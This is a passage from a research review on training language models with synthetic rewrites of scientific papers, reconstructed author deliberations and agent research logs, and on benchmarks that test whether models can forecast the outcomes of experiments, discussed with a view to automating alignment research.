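On 200 Wikipedia passages, increasing the number of synthetic texts per passage from five to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%. Tang and colleagues generated up to 3,200 texts per passage. They found that generators trained by reinforcement learning do well when they write a small amount, but their text becomes less varied as the amount grows. In another approach, *EmbGen* (2026) groups parts of a corpus by similarity and has a model write questions and answers from each group.

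These results also suggest that the failure of paraphrasing does not extend to all forms of rewriting. Inferring consequences or inventing a case study also rewrites the source, but it makes the generator apply the material. That is useful for an experimental result with clear implications, but for a conceptual argument it adds the generator's own judgement about what follows to the training text.

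The test closest to a specialist science used 15 lecture transcripts, totaling 124,000 tokens, from courses in subjects such as data science and machine learning. Yang expanded them with EntiGraph to up to 32 million tokens, and accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%. The method therefore works on technical material, though the gain was only a third of that on QuALITY. Some questions had several correct answers, which made them harder. The courses also teach well-known material that probably appeared many times in Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects found in only a few papers.

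### Errors from the generator and from new facts

To check the accuracy of the EntiGraph texts, Yang and his co-authors labelled 150 randomly chosen sentences by hand. About 53% were subjective. The source supported 94.4% of the others (95% confidence interval: 88.9% to 98.6%).

That is a good result for a single text, but the errors add up across a synthetic corpus of 455 million tokens. If about 5.6% of the factual sentences lack support, then around 2.6% of all sentences do. That is roughly 12 million tokens of unsupported claims, nine times the length of the original corpus. Scattered errors that contradict one another may do little harm, but a consistent misreading could recur in hundreds of texts, and the model would learn it as thoroughly as a true result. Yang expects more errors from difficult material such as research papers.

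The subjective sentences may be a bigger concern for alignment. Interpretation is part of understanding a story, and Yang does not count it as a fault. But in conceptual alignment research, people disagree about how strong an argument is or what a result implies. If half of a synthetic corpus consisted of one generator's opinions on these questions, the model could learn them as the views of the field.

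Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can also make it hallucinate more, even if the facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Miao and Kearns cite earlier work with the same finding. The EntiGraph model's summaries are somewhat reassuring because they contained few false claims about the articles it had learned from. They do not show whether the model became less reliable on other subjects, which a developer might not think to test.

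### Smaller gains in heavily trained models

Continued pretraining also helps less when the original model has already trained on a great deal of text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments, some of which continued the training of small models on code or mathematics. If $D_1$ is the number of tokens in the first stage of training and $D_2$ the number in the second, the loss on the new subject follows

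$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E$$

where the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results. A larger $D_1$ gives the model a better start. It also makes the exponent of $D_2$ less negative, so each further increase in specialist text lowers the loss by less. The same formula fitted best when a quarter of the second-stage text came from the original corpus, so mixing in general text does not remove the effect.

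Liew and Kato did their main fits on a model with only 100 million parameters, and they measured loss over large amounts of new text rather than recall of particular documents. Llama 3 8B had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens before it was trained on the EntiGraph corpus, and it still improved by almost 17 points. A heavily pretrained model can evidently still learn new documents. But the formula, together with Liu and colleagues' finding that specialist text works better when mixed in earlier, is a reason to add synthetic alignment text before the end of pretraining if possible.

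### Repeating the original text

A cheaper alternative to writing synthetic documents is to show the model the real ones more often. A common rule of thumb limits this to about four passes, but that rule comes from experiments in which the model saw the entire corpus repeatedly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more relevant case of a small corpus mixed with plenty of fresh general text. If the small corpus has $D_{\text{target}}$ tokens and makes up a share $h$ of a training run of $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens, the number of passes through it is

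$$r = \frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

For example, a corpus of 50 million tokens that makes up 0.5% of a 100-billion-token run gets ten passes.

The researchers did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their scarce text included German, mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The loss on this text was usually lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes, then rose as the model overfitted. The best number of passes was higher for longer training runs and lower for larger models. In one experiment with two scarce sources, it reached about 30 for the smallest collections.

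Each extra pass is worth less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues express the value of $r$ passes as an equivalent amount of fresh text:

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r_1$, fitted to the data, determines how quickly repeated passes lose value. If $r_1$ were 10, twenty passes through a corpus would be worth about as much as one pass through 9.5 times as much fresh text of the same kind, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11 times as much.

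Accepting a wider range of text often worked better than repeating a small set. When the researchers chose web pages by quality, training on the best 1% gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while training on the best 10% gave 2.33. The best 5% gave the lowest loss early in training, until the model had repeated them too often. By analogy, a developer might do better to add papers from neighbouring fields, such as interpretability and robustness, than to train on the core alignment papers a thirtieth time.

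Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of raw text in the EntiGraph experiment. Sedova and colleagues mixed the scarce text in from the start of training and measured loss, whereas the EntiGraph researchers trained a finished model on a much smaller corpus and asked it questions. Loss can fall without the model getting better at answering questions, as happened with the single-version biographies.

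Yang's bootstrapped pretraining experiments compare repetition and rewriting more directly. In the smallest run, one model trained on the real text 20 times. Another trained on it 12.5 times and then on synthetic documents for the rest of the run, and it did better. So synthetic text can help more than further repetition once a model has trained on the real text a dozen times. However, that experiment included no fresh general text, and repetition does more harm without it.

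### The conflict between recall and rarity

Rewriting improves recall, but in the experiments on crystals and DNA, models made more discoveries when their training data had more monofacts (facts that appear only once). Paraphrasing repeats facts, so few of the source's facts would still be monofacts after a 350-fold expansion.

The evidence for a conflict is indirect. The gain from monofacts disappeared when Uzunoglu and colleagues trained a model on the same examples several times, but they repeated identical text, and the gain may have disappeared partly because the model memorised that text. Rewritten texts differ each time, so they might cause less memorisation. They might equally well remove the gain, if what matters is that the answer has already appeared in training.

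EntiGraph also makes it harder to say what counts as a rare fact. It restates the facts in the source many times, but it may describe a particular relation between three concepts only once. If that description counts as a fact, the expansion adds monofacts as well as removing them. A developer could learn little from these new monofacts about how much remains to be discovered, because the generator derived them from the source. They could still be useful practice if they teach the model to work out connections itself.

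Adding 455 million synthetic tokens about a small field to a corpus of six trillion would increase its size by less than 0.01%, and the rest of the corpus would contain as many rare facts as before. Rare facts about DNA did help with crystals, but in that experiment every chemical system in the second stage of training also occurred only once. The experiment therefore does not show whether rare facts elsewhere can make up for heavy repetition within the field.

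A developer could also rewrite only part of the literature. In the simplest models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating everything equally had no effect because the probabilities stayed the same, whereas selective repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of their eight configurations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later repeated the experiment on the simplest models and found only a modest reduction, which did not grow steadily with the amount of repetition. A reasonable compromise might be to rewrite the results that researchers need constantly and leave the more peripheral ones as they are. This would resemble the experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a model learned more facts from half of the biographies than from all of them, but it is a guess that the same approach would help a model make discoveries.

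None of these studies varied the amount of rewriting and measured both recall and discovery. An experiment could do this by expanding the same source corpus by different amounts and adding general text to keep training length equal. It would test whether the models remembered the source and whether they could produce results published later. The materials database would suit this well, because its older records could be used for the recall questions and its newer ones for the discoveries. In alignment, the recall questions would be just as easy to write, but experts would have to judge many of the new ideas.

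## Training on scientific papers and on reconstructions of how they were written

Training on synthetic rewrites of a paper, as in EntiGraph, helps a model recall what the paper reports. But a finished paper contains little of the planning and judgement behind it, so it is unclear whether training on a field's papers makes a model better at research in that field.

### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science whose largest version had 120 billion parameters (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). The team wanted to know whether a small, carefully chosen corpus could replace the huge web collections used to train other models. Their corpus held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from ordinary web pages. They trained the models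 for about 4.25 passes over the corpus and stopped when the largest one began to overfit.

The model recalled scientific facts well. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, it wrote 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3 and 21.4% for BLOOM. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, while PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. But Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, scored 33.6%. Training on a broad corpus and then on specialist text can therefore work better than training almost entirely on science, at least when the broadly trained model is more than four times as large.

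These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the papers, because the models differed in many ways. Taylor and colleagues had also added 358 million tokens of example tasks to the corpus. Some of these were mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, which seem to have helped. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Galactica scored 35.8% when it answered directly and 41.3% when it wrote out its working first. The lower score was about the same as that of Chinchilla, a general model with 70 billion parameters. The examples that taught Galactica to write out its working came to nine million tokens, less than 0.01% of the corpus. The team included them because people do much of their reasoning in their heads and write down only the main steps, which leaves "missing data" in ordinary text.

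Meta withdrew its public demo of Galactica after three days, following an outcry over false and sometimes offensive output. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics who asked Galactica about their own fields reported that it used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. A year later, VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) quoted Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, as saying that the company had removed the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training.

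The Galactica demo's failure is weak evidence against training on papers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), the team admitted releasing a base model "without checks". Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that they had also made the demo's output more random, which improved the prose but made invented citations more common.

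Two of the problems would remain in a better-prepared model. Published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, so a model trained on them can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. As Taylor told Lambert, the newest knowledge in a field also has the fewest tokens about it. More passes through the same papers would not help a model tell a solid new result from a doubtful one.

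A smaller project also shows that a model can learn the form of scientific writing without gaining matching ability. In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026) trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model on 52 billion tokens of scientific text, mainly the source files of arXiv papers. The model became familiar with mathematical notation and the style of formal papers but did not follow instructions. Gupta evaluated it mainly by its loss on unseen scientific text, which measures little of a model's ability to do research.

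### Working backwards from a finished paper

If papers leave out the thinking behind them, a developer can have a model fill it in. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, did this for 1.8 million arXiv papers. For each paper, a generator model works through five steps:

1. It summarises every section.
2. From the title and the summaries, it writes a request that could have led someone to write the paper.
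3. It writes an overall plan, which the software combines with the summaries to form an outline.
4. For each section, it reads the real text together with summaries of the other sections. It then writes a deliberation, as if by the author, about what the section must establish and how it fits the argument.
5. It writes a last deliberation about what belongs in the abstract.

The software then puts the pieces in the order in which someone might have written them:

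$$R \to P \to (D_1, S_1) \to \dots \to (D_n, S_n) \to (D_A, A)$$

Here $R$ is the request, $P$ the plan, $D_i$ the deliberation before section $S_i$, and $D_A$ the deliberation before the abstract $A$. The sections and abstract keep their original wording, apart from the removal of figures, citations and similar material. A paper with six sections takes 15 calls to the generator. Three generators, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each expanded the whole collection of papers from about 30 billion tokens to between 57 and 60 billion.

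During training, the model sees the request but does not learn to predict it. It learns to predict everything else from left to right, so it must predict each deliberation before it sees the section that follows.

### Comparison with the same papers as plain text

Xu and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on several mixtures of 50 billion tokens each. Each mixture based on papers combined 20 billion tokens of educational web pages with 30 billion tokens of either plain papers or the expanded versions from one of the generators. The researchers also trained a model on web pages alone. All the runs used the same settings, and the models received the same fine-tuning before each kind of test.

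This design separates the effect of the added deliberation from the effects of further training and of scientific text. The model trained on web pages would also improve if any further training were enough, and plain papers would work equally well if scientific text were enough. The plain-paper model even had the advantage of being trained on roughly twice as much real scientific writing in 30 billion tokens, because about half of each expanded paper is generated text.

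The main test of academic writing was PAW-Bench, a set of 2,940 tasks that the researchers built from 735 papers posted after the training papers. The tasks include writing an abstract, explaining a method, drafting a research proposal and criticising a paper. Half of them come with no source text. GPT-5.5 wrote each task along with four to six weighted criteria, and a judge model gives an answer a score $s_k$ from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The result is

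$$\text{score} = 10\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The researchers used a fixed random sample of 300 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the main judge. The table also gives averages over four writing benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks, and the results of two reading tests:

| Continued pretraining | PAW-Bench | Writing average | Reasoning average | Questions about papers | Long documents |
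|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 51.9 | 46.3 | 39.8 | 37.0 |
| Web pages only | 53.7 | 51.1 | 44.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Plain papers | 57.5 | 52.1 | not reported | 35.9 | 38.0 |
| Expanded by the 4B generator | 59.5 | 54.3 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| Expanded by the 9B generator | 59.3 | 53.5 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| Expanded by the 27B generator | 58.9 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 40.2 |

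Plain papers raised the PAW-Bench score by 2.1 points, and expanded papers added another 1.4 to 2.0. Plain papers barely changed the writing average, while expanded papers raised it by 1.6 to 2.4 points over no continued pretraining. Each model had only one training run, so chance could explain part of any single difference. But all three sets of expanded papers beat plain papers on the writing average, and did so again when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro rescored the same answers. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the lead over plain papers on PAW-Bench grew from 1.4 to 2.0 points in the original scoring to 5.9 to 8.2 points in Gemini's. No humans scored the answers.

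Reasoning stayed close to its original level. The researchers reported no reasoning scores for the model trained on papers alone, so it is unclear whether the deliberation helped preserve reasoning or the papers would have been enough.

The reading results are mixed. On texts of up to 64,000 tokens, shown in the long-document column, the 9B and 27B versions did better than plain papers, but the 4B version did worse. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, plain papers scored 43.1, behind only the 27B version at 44.0. Some of the gain on longer texts may come from length alone, because about 94% of the plain papers fit within 32,000 tokens, while a third of the expanded ones have between 32,000 and 64,000. The test sets were also small, and Xu and colleagues treat these results only as supporting evidence.

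### What the comparison leaves open

The added text is the only planned difference from plain papers, but it changes the documents in several ways. It makes them longer, formats them as a request and a response, and exposes the model to the prose of newer models. The researchers did not test an equal amount of other generated text, such as the section summaries alone. If that had worked as well, the benefit would not depend on reconstructing a thought process. The trained model is unlikely to have simply copied a much stronger one, since the smallest generator led to the best average writing score.

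Fine-tuning had a larger effect on PAW-Bench than continued pretraining. The researchers replaced 10,000 of the fine-tuning examples with writing tasks built from papers in much the same way as the benchmark. Without any continued pretraining, this raised the score from 55.4 to 63.7. Adding continued pretraining on the 27B version of the expanded papers raised it only to 64.1, though it also raised the writing average by 2.0 points. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had neither the continued pretraining nor the writing tasks, scored 59.1 on PAW-Bench, about the same as the models trained on expanded papers without the writing tasks. So the controlled comparison shows that the added text helps, but not that a developer needs it to reach a given score.

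Planning a clear results section also doesn't show that a model can choose an informative experiment or notice that a result comes from a bug. The research proposals in PAW-Bench come closest to testing these skills, but a judge scores the text and nobody runs the experiment. In alignment research, the benefit of this training would most likely show up in reports and literature reviews.

### Deliberation with hindsight

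A generator infers the reconstructed deliberation from the finished paper, so it is not a record of what the authors thought. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the real deliberation "remains unknown". Working from the same 10,000 papers, the 9B generator used "wait" 7.3 times per 10,000 words of deliberation, and the 27B generator used it 2.0 times. Since the papers were the same, this difference comes from the generators and not from how the authors thought.

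Writing the request with hindsight also limits what a model can learn from the text. The instructions require the request to include the paper's goal, central method and intended evidence. For a paper on statistical models of count data, the reconstructed request names the rescaled beta distribution the method depends on. Choosing that distribution was presumably a large part of the research. The trained model is given this choice in the request, so it learns only how to carry it out and write it up.

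The plan has a similar problem. Its outline includes summaries of the results, so the model has read how the experiments turned out before it reaches them. Real researchers choose an experiment before they know the result, and often drop it if the result is disappointing. The instructions ask the generator to consider alternatives and expected results, but it makes up the alternatives and already knows the results. Training on such text may encourage a model to write plans in which every experiment succeeds. This would be harmful in safety research, where a good plan has to specify what would show that a method does not work.

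The reconstructions could still teach something useful, such as which controls a paper needs before it can support a causal claim. If the alignment literature has 100 million tokens, expanding it would give only about 200 million, far less than the 30 billion in each of these experiments. A mixture could use expanded papers from all of machine learning, including alignment.

### Full papers before fine-tuning

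A developer could also fine-tune a model directly on tasks from the field, without the extra training on papers. *LitBench* (Varvarigos, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects papers on a chosen subject, extracts the citations between them and turns the material into tasks. A model learns to complete abstracts, write the sentence in which one paper cites another, and pick out a cited paper from a list of eleven. The researchers tested the tool on quantitative biology, robotics and quantum physics, with 12,000 to 14,000 papers in each.

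To find out whether the full papers add anything, they continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on them before the same fine-tuning. Its accuracy at picking the cited paper rose in all three fields:

| Field | Fine-tuning only | Full papers, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Quantum physics | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Robotics | 55.7% | 56.2% |

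Average scores for generated titles, abstracts and citation sentences changed by at most 0.007 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the original text. Varvarigos and colleagues concluded that the gains were too small to justify the computation required.

This result does not show that full papers are useless as training data. The fine-tuning tasks already contained titles, abstracts and introductions from the field, so the model was trained on a good deal of text about it either way. The tests drew mostly on those same parts of a paper, whereas the details a researcher needs to repeat an experiment are usually in the methods section. The model was also very small. In biology and physics, its accuracy at judging whether one paper cited another was close to the 50% expected from guessing, with or without training on full papers.

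The subject of the fine-tuning papers did matter. With the same amount of training, a small model was 5 to 9 points more accurate at picking the cited paper when its tasks came from the right field than when they came from randomly chosen papers. So specialist literature can help a small model when it is turned into exercises. However, exercises in designing an alignment experiment are not as easy to produce automatically as citation exercises.

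### Logs of agents doing research

An AI agent's log avoids some of the problems with hindsight. It contains the commands the agent ran, the errors it met and the results it got, in order, and the agent made each choice before it knew the outcome.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) tests this kind of training on machine learning research. Agents work in automatically generated environments, and smaller models are then trained on logs of their attempts. Fine-tuning on logs from GPT-5 improved the overall score on MLGym, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, at every model size tested. The researchers also had a weaker open model, Qwen3-32B, make 6,000 attempts in 555 environments. Training on the 2,100 attempts they kept raised the average score by 3.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 3.2% for one with 14 billion.

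The gains are small, but MLGym is much closer to empirical alignment research than a writing benchmark is. In one of the study's tests, an agent receives the training script of a small language model and has to find settings that beat a baseline. This resembles trying to make a small model less deceptive when a benchmark scores each attempt. However, the study used the logs for fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so it shows that records of research can teach the skill, but not what effect the same records would have in pretraining.

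In software engineering, agent logs worked better when combined with material from real projects. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used both in midtraining. With agent logs alone, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 47.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Adding data from pull requests, the code changes that developers propose to a project, improved the result by 7.7%. By analogy, logs of alignment experiments might work best when mixed with alignment papers.

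Developers can also choose which parts of a log to emphasise. *AREX* (2026), which trains agents to answer difficult questions by searching the web and the scientific literature, gives extra weight to steps where an agent finds decisive evidence or corrects a wrong turn. Authors usually leave such steps out of published papers.

Logs are easiest to collect where a program can run the experiment and return a score. For conceptual alignment research, no environment can check whether an agent's argument has failed, so a log would contain only the agent's opinion of its progress. Some people have proposed recording real alignment researchers at work instead, including the ideas they try and give up.

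## Training models to predict the results of experiments

When researchers choose between experiments, they rely on predictions of how each would turn out. Most research judgement is hard to grade, but anyone can check a prediction once the experiment has run. Published papers also provide thousands of past results to train on. Predicting results is therefore one of the few ways to measure whether training on a field's literature improves a model's judgement as well as its recall.

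### Telling a real abstract from an altered one

An early test came from neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each one so that the background and methods stayed the same but the result changed, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease. The test-taker has to pick the original. Models do not answer in words. Instead, the researchers compute the perplexity of each version,

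$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss per token on that text. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences containing the result, so they had also been using the background and methods.

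The team then trained one of the seven-billion-parameter models further on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 neuroscience journals. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored about three percentage points higher, or six more abstracts right out of 200. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers alone also beat the experts. So a field's own papers can be enough for this test, but a general model already has most of the ability before the extra training.

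BrainBench probably does not fully measure research judgement. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed scientific text did as well on it as models trained on normal text, which suggests that success on the test depends more on statistical patterns in abstracts than on anything like a scientist's reasoning. Authors also already know the result when they write an abstract's background and methods, so those sections may hint at it.

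Models lose most of their lead over experts when the format is harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked for predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some as numbers or free text. Models got 14% to 26% right and experts about 20%. Experts were also better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence.

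### Comparing two machine learning ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to alignment research. Each question lists a set of benchmarks and two ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety training). The forecaster predicts which idea will do better on more of the benchmarks.

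A language model extracted the ideas and results from conference papers and summarised each idea without its results. It summarised older methods from the papers that introduced them, because authors often describe competing methods briefly and sometimes unfairly. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's experiments, so they were tested under the same conditions. The researchers dropped ties and pairs compared on fewer than three benchmarks. They kept 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and student annotators corrected the test pairs over four rounds.

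The forecasting system first searches for earlier papers on the two ideas or their components and summarises the relevant ones. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of the 6,000 training pairs, then predicts which idea did better. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with the same search but no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not help.

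The 51.9% looks like guessing, but the scoring rule makes it hard to interpret. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. If a model is consistent on a share $c$ of the pairs and right on a share $a$ of those, its score is

$$\text{accuracy} = c \times a$$

A model that always chose the first idea would score zero, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A model could score 52% by being consistent on 65% of the pairs and right on 80% of those. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from greater consistency rather than better judgement.

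Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate person on each topic gives 27 correct pairs. The system's lead over the majority vote is large but amounts to only seven pairs, and at most 12 of the 45 pairs were about alignment.

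A final test used 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. The ideas had never appeared in public, and researchers had spent an average of about 103 hours implementing each one. The system predicted 21 of the 33 results correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

The system might also have relied on superficial features of the descriptions. A language model proposed 289 such features, for example more complex mathematics in the better idea. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature favored the winner and 68.5% where it favored the loser. The system seems to use some of these features without depending on them.

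### Predicting the next paper

Another way to test a model's judgement is to have it predict what a field will do next. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, with the second half of that period reserved for testing. Its seven tasks are to predict a paper's title and abstract, its authors, the earlier work a team will build on, a paper's citations after a year, which papers later work will combine, trends in single topics, and trends in pairs of topics.

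In the first task, the model reads the titles and abstracts of the references most important to a future paper and writes that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 then rates how similar the result is to the real one, from 1 to 10:

| Source of the predicted abstract | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same broad category | 1.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on the task | 3.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned on the task | 4.03 |
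| One of the paper's own key references, unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 agent with access to earlier papers | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

After task-specific training, the small models did worse than a method that copied a reference. General ability mattered far more here than task-specific training, though Ajith and colleagues did not fine-tune a frontier model, which would have been a closer comparison to the tuned GPT-4.1. Access to earlier papers added only 0.22 points for GPT-5.

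One target paper, which is close to alignment research, finds a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates whether a question is answerable. The GPT-5 agent proposed much the same study, including an experiment that intervened along that direction, and scored 9. But the agent's prompt contained the target paper's references, one of which described similar directions for true and false statements. Choosing which earlier work to combine is a large part of having an idea, and the authors had already done it.

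A close match also shows only that a model anticipated what people chose to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which similarly tests models on later papers, warns that researchers may have neglected a better idea. But in a blinded study, experts judged the AI proposals that matched no later paper to be less feasible than human papers the models had failed to anticipate, so unusual taste doesn't explain the whole gap.

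### Training, general ability and evidence in the prompt

Fine-tuning on outcomes improved GPT-4.1 by about 25 points but improved an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, by only about nine, from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge. Its pretraining data ends in June 2024, while GPT-3.5-turbo's ends in September 2021. If they are right, the model gains knowledge from papers in pretraining, and fine-tuning on outcomes teaches it to use that knowledge. The comparison can't confirm this, because GPT-4.1 is also better in many other ways. A proper test would compare two equally capable models with different cutoff dates.

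Small models can also learn this kind of comparison. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned small models on results from public leaderboards, and they matched or beat frontier models. But small models did poorly in *PreScience*, perhaps because writing a new idea is much harder than choosing between two finished ones.

Retrieved papers helped only when the model got enough detail. On 600 of the machine learning pairs, untuned GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without search, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Abstracts made it favour older ideas. In the natural sciences, background chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three points, while background that the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to tell which earlier knowledge is relevant to a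 prediction.

Frontier models have since become much better forecasters without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models the code for a machine learning task, its current score and a proposed change. The models correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 69% to 82% of the changes. Half of the changes were meant to lower the score, which may have made the direction easier to guess.

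The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in outcomes ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under a simple model with normally distributed gains, measured from the average idea,

$$\text{expected gain of the top-ranked idea} = \sqrt{R^2} \times \text{expected gain of the best idea}$$

so choosing by its forecasts would achieve about 70% of the possible gain. More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models but not of the other two.

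Giving a model records of earlier experiments can improve predictions more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collects 2,653 such records, which took nearly 172,000 GPU-hours to produce. In one setting, models ranked changes to the pretraining of a small Olmo model. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between predicted and real gains ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with records from the same setting in the prompt. The worst model with records therefore beat the best one without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort brought it to 0.89.

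Records from other pretraining projects helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also lead to wrong predictions. For example, a simple statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser (a method for updating a model's weights) would improve a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped in other projects. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records.

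Unlike most published papers, these records include the changes that failed. A log of an alignment team's own past experiments might therefore improve forecasts more than extra papers in pretraining would, but nobody has compared the two.

### Publication dates and hindsight

A correct forecast doesn't show that a model can predict results if it has already read them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but has a low perplexity has probably been memorised. The BrainBench abstracts did not show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones were more likely to have circulated as preprints.

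In the machine learning study, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date. The strongest check is the test on unpublished ideas, where accuracy was 13 points lower than on the main test. That test had only 33 pairs, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 78%, so the drop could be chance. In *PreScience*, models whose training data extended into the test period did no better than GPT-5, whose data did not.

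Selecting papers by date cannot rule out hindsight in the questions, because a summary of a finished paper describes the version of the idea that the researchers kept after their own trials. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by running new experiments and collecting forecasts for every change, including those that failed.

Test sets built from papers also go out of date, because newer models will have trained on those papers. This is a particular problem in a small field like alignment, where researchers would have to wait for enough new results after each model's training cutoff or run experiments specifically for the test.

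### Good forecasts and good experiments

The experiment most likely to succeed is not always the one worth running. If a forecaster correctly gives an experiment a probability $p$ of success, the information gained by running it is on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.29 at $p = 0.95$. A developer who just wants a better score should try the second experiment, while a researcher who wants to learn something may prefer the first. An automated researcher with such a forecaster would therefore also need a reason for choosing one experiment over another.

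*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models forecast experimental results and how well they choose experiments. It has eight machine learning tasks, including defending models against adversarial prompts. In these tasks, the model under test proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The best human attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

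Forecasts of individual scores were still far from perfect. For 1,173 of the experiments, the researchers measured each forecast's error relative to the usual change between scores in that run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The models' error was about halfway between the two. A model can evidently choose experiments well without predicting their scores precisely, perhaps because it can adjust after each result. The strongest human researchers did better than the models in one respect, because they measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

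### Which alignment results a model can forecast

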